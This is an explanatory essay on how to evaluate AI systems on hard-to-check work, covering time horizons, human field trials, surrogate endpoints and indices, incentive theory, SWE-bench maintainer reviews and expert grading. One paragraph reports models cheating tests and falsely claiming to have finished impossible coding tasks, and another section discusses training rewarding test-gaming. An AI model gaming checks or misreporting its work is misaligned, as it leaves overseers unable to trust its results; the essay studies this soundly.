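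AI prices change, so a task's cost can fall without the task getting easier, for example if the same model is half the price next year. Evaluators could deal with this by keeping dated sets of tasks, each with its own prices. Measuring cost also doesn't by itself solve the problem of fuzziness, because a clean task and a fuzzy task can cost the same.

In ADeLe, a method published by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, a language model scores each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of things like logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of a particular field. The researchers then work out the level of each demand at which an AI system starts to fail. These levels form a profile of the system, with a separate limit for each ability instead of a single time horizon. An evaluator can compare this profile with the demands of a new question.

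Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks. Microsoft, which took part in the research, reported that the method was right about 88% of the time when predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly. It did better than predictors that used the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The 88% is less impressive if a model gets most questions right anyway, since always predicting success would then also score well. The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is more important because evaluators want to extrapolate in this way.

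Even so, the questions came from benchmarks with answers to score against. An evaluator could rate a design review on the same scales and might find that it needs more specialist knowledge than any of the company's bugs. But someone would still have to grade some design reviews to test the resulting prediction.

### How test tasks differ from work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources, rarely punish a single mistake, and mostly take place in an environment that does not change on its own. At the booking company, by contrast, customers keep making bookings while an engineer repairs the database, and one wrong command could delete their records.

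The tasks also need little background knowledge of a particular company or program. To see how much this matters, the researchers asked outside contractors to fix a handful of real issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. One issue needed simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the AI systems almost always failed.

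A horizon of two hours therefore seems to refer to two hours of work by a skilled newcomer. If the booking company's own engineer needs two hours for a job, a newcomer might need ten hours or more, and that is probably the better figure to compare with the horizon. (The contractor comparison covers only four issues, so nobody should multiply by 5 or 18 with any confidence.)

The same problem makes it hard to compare METR's results with data from AI companies. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam contrasts such results with the much longer horizons in METR's chart and in forecasts based on it. He concludes that the chart badly overstates what AI can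 do at work.

He may be right, but part of the gap could come from the units. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers' time, a three-hour task might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, based on the contractor figures. That range overlaps with METR's horizons for models in 2026. Both sets of results could be roughly correct, but a manager at OpenAI who used METR's number to decide what to delegate would still expect too much of the models.

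OpenAI's figures also show large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The success rate was lowest for writing code, even though code is easier to test than a judgement about whether a training run looks healthy. The tasks may have differed in length or in the background knowledge they needed. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't assume that an AI system will do well at a category of work just because the work sounds checkable.

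### What happened when people used the systems

Benchmarks usually test an AI system by itself, without the people who would use it at work. In 2025, METR ran a field trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

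The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. An employer who had only asked them would have wrongly concluded that AI made them faster.

This result is consistent with the time horizons of those models, because the horizon compares an AI system with a newcomer, and these programmers already knew the work well. They also had to explain the task to the AI, wait, and check what it had written. Still, the result shows that a company could not have inferred a saving from the benchmark scores alone.

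METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. The programmers used the tools of late 2025. Those from the first trial worked 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited programmers worked 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true saving is likely larger. The 19% slowdown isn't a finding about current models, and the follow-up doesn't give a precise figure to replace it.

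AI models do well on written biology tests, which has led to concern that they could help inexperienced people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. In the second trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to leading AI models of mid-2025 and the other with access only to the internet. Both groups attempted the same series of tasks in a real laboratory.

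In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on this measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on one where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

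Novices with AI did not complete the work easily, so a prediction from the written tests that they would have been able to do so would have been wrong. But the trial doesn't show that the help was negligible, because the range includes more than a doubling of the success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

Both trials are evidence against inferring people's performance directly from a benchmark score, but neither shows that benchmark scores are useless for predicting it. Showing that would require testing several models in the same setting and finding that those with higher scores didn't help people more. The follow-up with programmers comes closest to such a comparison, and it weakly suggests that better models did help more.

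### Whether training on checkable tasks improves fuzzy work

A related question for developers is whether training a system on more and more tasks with automatic scoring will also make it better at tasks that nobody can score.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on the optimistic view that results on checkable tasks will carry over to other work once the training is broad enough. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in connection with this view. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about a plan to have AI systems do most of the research needed to make their successors safe.

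There are several reasons to expect some carry-over. Models have improved at Epoch AI's unnamed game without any apparent training on it. They have also acquired habits that would be useful in almost any work, such as abandoning an approach that fails. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed attempts, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The same habit could also help with work that is harder to check, such as dropping a bad argument in a design review.

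Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is poor evidence of carry-over from checkable tasks. Developers can train models on people's feedback about writing, as they can for summaries, so the skill may not come from training on mathematics or code at all. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish such tasks from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed and training on people's approval would reward errors that people reliably miss.

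This objection removes one piece of evidence for carry-over, but it isn't evidence against it. Training on code could have improved models' writing as well. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the additional checkable tasks and one without, and have people compare the two models' writing without knowing which was which.

A more modest plan is to train on a checkable task that closely resembles the fuzzy one. For example, Bowkis and colleagues consider training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, with the goal of having it design experiments that reveal whether an AI model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and a system that does well at prediction may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the system has learned to predict the results of bad tests.

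They think the deeper problem is that nobody can directly measure whether skills carry over to a task without being able to evaluate that task. A developer would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the fuzzy work itself.

I think this is right for the hardest cases, such as judging whether a superhuman AI is safe, but many experiments are still possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of substitute. One uses tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson can't, and keeps the expert's verdict as the answer key. The other uses research questions that scientists settled after the model's training data ended. Using older models would make more such questions available. These substitutes can show whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement on questions whose answers come later, but not on questions that are never answered.

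A system rewarded for passing checks may learn to pass them by any means, and that habit could also carry over to other work. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those figures come from the developers' own reports, and impossible tasks create an unusually strong incentive to cheat. A company would notice a faked bug fix fairly quickly, but it could take years to discover that a design review, which has no clear check, only looked thorough.

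Epoch AI treats the question as open. It considers it entirely possible that performance falls off very little on tasks that are harder to verify, but says that carry-over becomes less clear the further a task is from the training data. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful. This shows that models were still bad at one hard-to-verify task in late 2026, but not whether they had been getting better at it. To find out, METR would need to give the same assignment to several generations of models and ask its staff for finer grades than useful or not useful, since any progress would be hidden if every model's work were graded not useful.

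## When a proxy can stand in for the real outcome

The booking company wants to know what an AI system's bug fixes will cost it over the next three years, but it has to decide sooner, so it counts the fixes that pass its tests. It also wants to know whether the system's design reviews lead to better databases, but it settles for a senior engineer's judgment. Both measures are proxies, and people usually defend a proxy by saying it correlates with the outcome.

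An evaluator needs a proxy that responds to a change in the same way as the real outcome does, and correlation between the two doesn't guarantee this. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. A large trial then found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those who took a placebo. The correlation was real, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats didn't capture.

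### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a proxy that stands in for an outcome such as death. A trial that uses one can be shorter and include fewer patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a test of whether treatments affect the surrogate differently must also be a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently.

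To make this something a statistician can check, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. In simplified form, the criterion is:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For a surrogate to stand in for the real outcome, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help us predict the outcome once we know the patient's surrogate result. The surrogate result itself must also help predict the outcome.

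Suppose a trial compares two cancer drugs by how often tumours disappear. Tumour disappearance can stand in for survival only if the death rate is the same for both drugs among patients whose tumours disappeared, and also the same for both among patients whose tumours remained. This criterion fails if one drug has a life-threatening side effect or does more to shrink the tumours it doesn't remove.

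A surrogate can be hard to define in a way that works for every patient. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of advanced cancer has to be broad enough that women who don't meet it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women who do meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to satisfy the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

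A surrogate can also be valid for one comparison and invalid for another. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol, because those drugs protect the heart in a different way.

For the booking company, the "treatment" could be having an AI system instead of an engineer write a fix. Passing the tests is a valid surrogate for this comparison if, among fixes that pass, those written by the AI system cost as much to maintain as those written by engineers. The company may have used its tests for years to compare its engineers' work, but that experience doesn't show whether this condition holds, because engineers who get the code right may also tend to document it, and an AI system may not.

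To check Prentice's criterion, researchers need cases in which they recorded the treatment, the proxy and the true outcome. Even then, few proxies will meet it exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. An evaluator can still use the criterion to look for weaknesses in a proxy, by asking how a change could affect the outcome without affecting the proxy.

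### Combining several proxies into an index

One way to capture more of a treatment's effect is to use several proxies at once. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues show how to combine short-term results into a single prediction of a long-term outcome. They assume that researchers have two sets of data:

| | Treatment | Short-term results | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
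| Experiment | Known | Known | Not known yet |
| Historical records | Not known | Known | Known |

The method has three steps:

1. Use the historical records to estimate what long-term outcome to expect from each combination of short-term results.
2. Use that relationship to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

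Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

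This prediction relies on two assumptions besides a fair experiment. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion, which here means that smaller classes must affect graduation only through the two scores. But smaller classes may also improve skills that such tests don't fully capture, and then the prediction will be wrong. The second, comparability, means that a pupil in the experiment has the same chance of finishing school as a similar pupil with the same scores in the historical records.

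Nobody can test surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a job-training programme in California, for which they had nine years of results from four places. They withheld the long-term outcomes from Riverside and the records of who received training in the other three. The first six quarters of data were enough to predict the programme's long-term effects in Riverside fairly closely. For employment, the method also reduced the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35%.

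This success supports using the same index for similar training programmes, but not for changes in class size. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices, recording which short-term results have matched long-term outcomes for each kind of programme. AI evaluators could build a similar library for different kinds of work. They would have to keep checking the entries, because an index that was reliable for older models may not be reliable for a new one.

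Businesses often use a much simpler version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies use proxy metrics, describes the "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. Weighting the short-term results properly can matter. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions from a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But a policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform what the company was already doing.

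An index can mislead even when the treatment works entirely through the short-term results. Suppose keen customers of the booking program both log in often and renew their subscriptions. The records then show a strong link between logins and renewals, but much of it comes from keenness. If the company sends reminders that make people log in more, the index will predict too many renewals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This could happen if the reminders got many indifferent customers to log in but put off a few keen ones.

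The company could build an index for its bug fixes. For each old fix, its records might show whether the tests passed, how many lines changed, how well the engineer explained the change, and how many hours of repair it needed later. The company could then use the first three measures to predict the repair hours for an AI system's fixes. Comparability is the weak point, because an engineer who explains a fix carefully has probably understood the bug, but an AI system may write an equally careful explanation of a fix that doesn't work.

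For product decisions, the company can't build an index because it has no record of what its rejected options would have earned. Some scientific work is an intermediate case. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes designing the virus shells that carry gene therapies. When a therapy's eventual benefit is unavailable or delayed, the grader can score a laboratory measurement instead. Researchers could test how well that measurement predicts the benefit once they have data on both for enough designs.

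### When people earn a bonus for the measured part of a job

Surrogate methods were developed for patients and pupils, who usually have no reason to improve the surrogate for its own sake, but employees do if their pay depends on it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder at them, but it can draw effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

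Suppose an engineer at the booking company works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between making code correct and making it easy to maintain. On a flat salary, she splits her time evenly because her manager asked her to. If the company starts paying a bonus for each test that passes, every hour she spends making code easier to maintain costs her money, so she spends all 40 hours on passing tests. If code that nobody can maintain is worth very little, the company would have done better without the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be best to pay no bonus even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

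In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) used an angle to describe how far a performance measure is from what the employer values. On a graph with effort on correctness along one axis and effort on maintainability along the other, one arrow points in the direction that adds the most value, and another points in the direction that raises the measured score fastest. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point the same way, which means the measure causes no distortion, and 0 when they are at right angles, which means rewarding the score adds no value.

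Suppose the company values correctness and maintainability equally, so its value arrow is (1, 1). Its tests measure only correctness, so their arrow is (1, 0). The cosine is:

cos θ = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

To calculate the loss, let c and m be the effort that an engineer puts into correctness and maintainability. The work is worth c + m, and the effort costs the engineer (c² + m²) / 2. The best choice is c = m = 1, which gives a net benefit of 2 − 1 = 1. An engineer who earns a bonus only for correctness chooses m = 0. The company's best bonus then leads to c = 1, which gives a net benefit of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Rewarding only the tests therefore achieves half of the possible net benefit, which is the square of 0.71.

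This calculation makes the tests look slightly better than the example of the 40-hour week does. The engineer has no reason to work on maintainability, but the bonus doesn't take any effort away from it, because doing more of one task doesn't make the other harder.

Baker's angle is different from a correlation. Test results and customer satisfaction might both rise in months when the engineers happen to get easy bugs. The two would then correlate strongly, even if extra effort to pass tests didn't make customers happier. Conversely, rewarding the engineer for the company's profit would distort her effort very little, because profit reflects both correct code and maintainable code. But profit correlates only weakly with what she does, because her work has such a small effect on it.

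### Why training on a proxy can break it

A proxy can predict an outcome very well and then fail once developers train models to score highly on it. Suppose the company has tried four AI systems. Their correctness scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and their maintainability scores happen to be the same. Although the tests measure only correctness, they predict each system's overall value, the average of the two scores, without error.

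The developer of the best system then trains it on similar tests until its correctness reaches 10. Based on the old pattern, the developer expects an overall value of 10. If maintainability has stayed at 8, the true value is 9. If maintainability has fallen to 5, the true value is 7.5, which is lower than before the training even though the test score went up.

Among the original four systems, higher scores came from being better at programming in general, which also made the code easier to maintain. After the extra training, a higher score can come from something that helps only with tests. In Prentice's terms, this training is a new treatment, and the company has no evidence that its surrogate is valid for that treatment. The surrogate could still be valid, and the old prediction is right if the training also raises maintainability to 10.

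Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give an example from self-driving cars. A developer might train a car to imitate human drivers and score it on how well it predicts their routes. Most driving is routine, so the system can raise its average score by predicting small movements on wide, empty roads more accurately, even if it gets worse at rare hazards, which hardly affect the average. It would then be a more dangerous driver despite its higher score, even though it hasn't deceived anybody.

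The comparison with paid workers helps explain why this happens, but training differs from a bonus in several ways. An engineer's time is limited, so spending more of it on tests leaves less for documentation. A model can often write both with very little extra computation, so training on tests doesn't have to make documentation worse unless the developer also limits the model's output length or something else forces a trade-off between the two. Training on tests may even improve documentation, if well-organised code is easier for the model to get right.

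An engineer usually knows what her manager wants and may care about it. She might refuse to delete a failing test, even if nobody would notice. Reinforcement learning, however, strengthens whatever behavior scored well, whether or not anyone wanted it. Over millions of attempts, a model can also find ways to score highly that no engineer would have thought of.

The remedies differ too. An employer can reduce distortion by making the bonus smaller, because the engineer weighs it against other things she cares about. But if a developer halves every reward in training, the same behaviour still earns the highest reward. To get a similar effect, the developer can stop training earlier or penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. People liked Stiennon and colleagues' summaries less after too much optimisation, which suggests that the amount of training matters a great deal.

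Luck is also less of a problem in training than in employment. Baker's model includes risk because employers have to compensate employees who dislike having their pay depend on chance. An AI model needs no such compensation, so random errors in the reward mostly mean that training needs more attempts. But the model can learn the wrong thing from a systematic error, however many attempts it makes.

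### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good place to test these ideas, because researchers can compare automated tests with the judgement of the people who would have to maintain the code. When METR reviewed 15 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions in August 2025 and found none ready to merge, or add to the project, it also recorded what was wrong with each one:

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
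|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but almost no evidence about the rest. This is similar to the booking company's example, where the tests measure only correctness. Only four solutions passed, so the similarity in the lower rows could be partly luck. The model couldn't see the maintainers' tests, so it couldn't write code just to satisfy them. METR also excluded runs where the model found the human solution online.

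In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-generated solutions to 95 of the problems. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each solution, and asked them to review it as they normally would and decide whether they would merge it.

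The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions. All had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% this time. They rated the average human solution as about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over fairly small problems.

Without this comparison, METR would have blamed the AI systems for rejections that human programmers also receive. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores on average, compared with about 35 points before it. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

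These results suggest that the tests fail Prentice's criterion for comparing human and AI code. Among solutions that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted human ones more often than AI ones, so the test results didn't fully account for the difference in acceptance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the human programmers could revise their work after feedback, while the AI systems had one attempt. A maintainer may also have recognised a human solution from the project's history. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the AI solutions to be accepted.

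The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. These reasons also show why test scores can miss progress. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost equal on the tests, with 60 and 63 passing solutions, but METR found that the newer model's improvement was mostly in code quality. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument about bonuses, since an unmeasured part of the work got better. We don't know whether it got better because of training on tests or because the developer worked on code quality separately.

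The choice of grader also has a large effect on time horizons. METR estimated that Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes on these problems when graded by the tests, but only 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Whether the gap is growing is much less clear. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was almost indistinguishable from noise when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

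If a company halved every SWE-bench score to estimate the share of usable fixes, the result would be an autosurrogate, with a conversion factor estimated from models that are now at least a year old. The factor could easily differ for newer models or for projects with lower standards. A maintainer's decision is also still a proxy for the booking company's real concern, the cost of the code over three years. Neither METR study followed the code long enough to measure that cost.

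### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can also underestimate a system. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name would fail.

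If the other 362 problems had no such flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would still be affected. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution may know the name the test requires, while a model that solves the problem by itself does not. Scores near the top of the benchmark could therefore partly measure memory.

The audit seems to conflict with METR's results. METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid solutions to only one problem, though the sample was small and not random. The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR looked at whether the tests had rejected solutions that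 a maintainer would accept. If an AI solution fails an unfair test, a maintainer might still reject it because it is badly written.

The booking company can look for both errors in its own tests. It could ask an engineer to read 20 AI fixes that passed and 20 that failed, without saying which are which. The tests miss something the company cares about if the engineer would reject many of the passing fixes, and they require something it doesn't need if the engineer would accept many of the failing ones. An engineer who read only the passing fixes would never find the second problem, but companies may be inclined to check only those because they are the ones they plan to use.

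### Predicting results on tasks nobody can run

Sometimes evaluators can't observe the true outcome for even a few cases. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system would help someone carry out a biological attack can't ask people to attempt one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose testing safe proxy tasks and measuring how similar they are to the dangerous task. They want to estimate uplift, which they define as a ratio:

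U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If people with AI score twice as high as people with only ordinary tools such as web search, uplift (U) is 2. Before using a proxy task to predict uplift on a task they can't run, researchers would check whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks that they can safely run.

To measure similarity, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task with a list of numbers. Their example uses 18 numbers, covering features such as how complex the task is, which fields of knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns the lists for two tasks into a similarity score, and researchers would use past results to estimate how likely a proxy with that score is to be valid.

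In an invented example, a harmless laboratory task and a dangerous planning task have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The method needs real data, because with the same made-up settings, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The proposed standard is also unclear. The main text requires a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (R² > 0.25), but the appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

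Such studies could rule out bad proxies. If uplift on one harmless laboratory task fails to predict uplift on another, researchers shouldn't use it to predict uplift on a dangerous one. But a good result can't show that the relationship holds for the dangerous task, because nobody measures uplift on that task. Also, a proxy task is safe because it differs from the real one. In the invented example, the two tasks have similar ratings for complexity and knowledge, and differ most in their risk ratings.

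Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, to avoid running a new human trial for every version. Researchers would estimate the relationship from trials of older models, and run new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This is similar to a surrogate index, and it would have the same weakness if developers trained newer models on those benchmarks. The spot checks are therefore essential, and they should include some models with low predicted uplift. Otherwise researchers would miss models whose uplift they had underestimated.

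### Holding some proxies out of training

Developers already test models on examples they left out of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest leaving out whole proxies too. If a developer trains a system to satisfy some requirements, an evaluator can check whether it also satisfies others that weren't used in training.

In their framework, a proxy has three parts: a way of scoring, a set of situations to score, and a pass mark. A self-driving car might have one proxy for ordinary roads and another for hazards. Because each proxy has its own pass mark, very accurate driving on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions, as it could if the scores were averaged.

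If a developer has trained the booking company's system on bug tests, useful held-out proxies would be how long another engineer needs to change the code a month later, how many security flaws a specialist finds, and how fast the program runs with ten times as many customers. If the system improves on both these and the bug tests, it has probably become better at programming. If it improves only on the bug tests, the company has a reason to distrust them.

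Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many held-out proxies an evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a system that falls short of the pass mark by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on more than a tenth of all requirements. It is enough to draw 60 proxies at random, score 35 new examples for each, and accept the system only if it passes all 60. A system that bad would pass at most 5% of the time. (This doesn't mean that a system which passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how many bad systems people submit.)

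The test requires 2,100 scored examples. A program could score them quickly, but an engineer who spent an afternoon on each would need more than eight years. The test can also reject a good system, because one that barely meets a pass mark may score below it by chance. If a developer uses the results to improve the system, the held-out proxies become part of its training, and the evaluator has to draw new ones.

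The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements from which the evaluator drew the 60. Somebody has to write that collection, and the mathematics cannot show that it includes everything people care about. A thousand slightly different bug tests would count as a thousand proxies while leaving out maintainability. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might miss the same things as the system under test. If both overlook the case of a customer in another time zone booking at midnight, the system can pass every held-out proxy and still get the date wrong.

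## Using experts, rubrics and AI models as graders

The booking company can time how long an engineer needs to change the AI system's code a month later, but it has no such measurement for a design review. Instead, a senior engineer reads the review and says whether it is good, so the company needs to know when it can rely on her judgement.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined why their views of experts differed so much. They concluded that intuitive skill requires situations with signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with timely, clear feedback.

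Experienced nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it. They can learn to do this because infected babies show real signs, and the nurses soon learn from the test whether they were right. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead learn much less from experience, because the cues are weak and the feedback is slow or ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure in fields where there is little to learn.

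Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between. He was infecting them himself, but each correct prediction made him more confident in his ability to predict the disease.

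Design review gives engineers little clear feedback to learn from. A senior engineer may have seen only a dozen large database changes in twenty years, and their results came late and had many other causes. She also rarely learns how the plans she rejected would have turned out. Evaluators turn to experts because a task lacks feedback, but those people would have needed that feedback to become experts. Without known outcomes, evaluators also can't tell which experts are best.

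Experts make mistakes even on questions with definite answers. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that evaluators have repeatedly found that an AI model's solution was correct and the one from the expert who wrote the question was wrong. Evaluators could catch those mistakes because somebody could work through the problem again, but they might never catch a mistaken verdict on a design review.

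### What experts can judge without the outcome

The best reply is that someone can be an expert on part of a task, which Kahneman and Klein called fractionated expertise. The senior engineer has had little feedback on whether companies do better after changing databases, but plenty on smaller matters. She has restored lost records from backups, watched searches slow down as tables grew, and found that two programs expected dates in different formats. If the AI system approves a plan that deletes the old customer records before copying them, she can point to the step that would lose the data, and another engineer can confirm it.

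Her judgement is therefore more reliable when she rejects a review than when she approves one. A fatal error is enough to show that a review is bad, but a review in which she finds no error may still recommend the wrong database for reasons she wouldn't recognise. The company could use her grades to claim that one review in ten contains a serious error visible to an experienced engineer, but not that the other nine would lead to better databases.

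Experts also agree more about clear failures than about small differences in quality. If three engineers independently reject the same review for the same reason, that is good evidence the review is bad, even though none of them has a proven record of predicting how databases turn out. When they disagree about which of two competent reviews is better, the company learns mainly that the difference is small or that the engineers value different things.

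### Comparing work without knowing who did it

OpenAI used expert comparisons to grade a wide range of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Each task includes a request, often with files, and a professional's response to it. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

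The researchers used 220 of these tasks to compare models. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which ones came from an AI system. A model's headline score was the share of comparisons in which graders judged its work at least as good as the professional's. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

This method doesn't require anyone to write down what good work is. A grader can weigh accuracy, structure, style and relevance together, and can prefer a solution that nobody anticipated. But each comparison took over an hour of expert time on average. The comparisons were also not completely blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

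Comparing two pieces of work shows which is better, but not whether either is good enough. If two design reviews both miss a flaw that would lose customer records, one of them still wins. To find out how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common rating was that the work was usable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covered things like dangerous advice or insulting a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human version.

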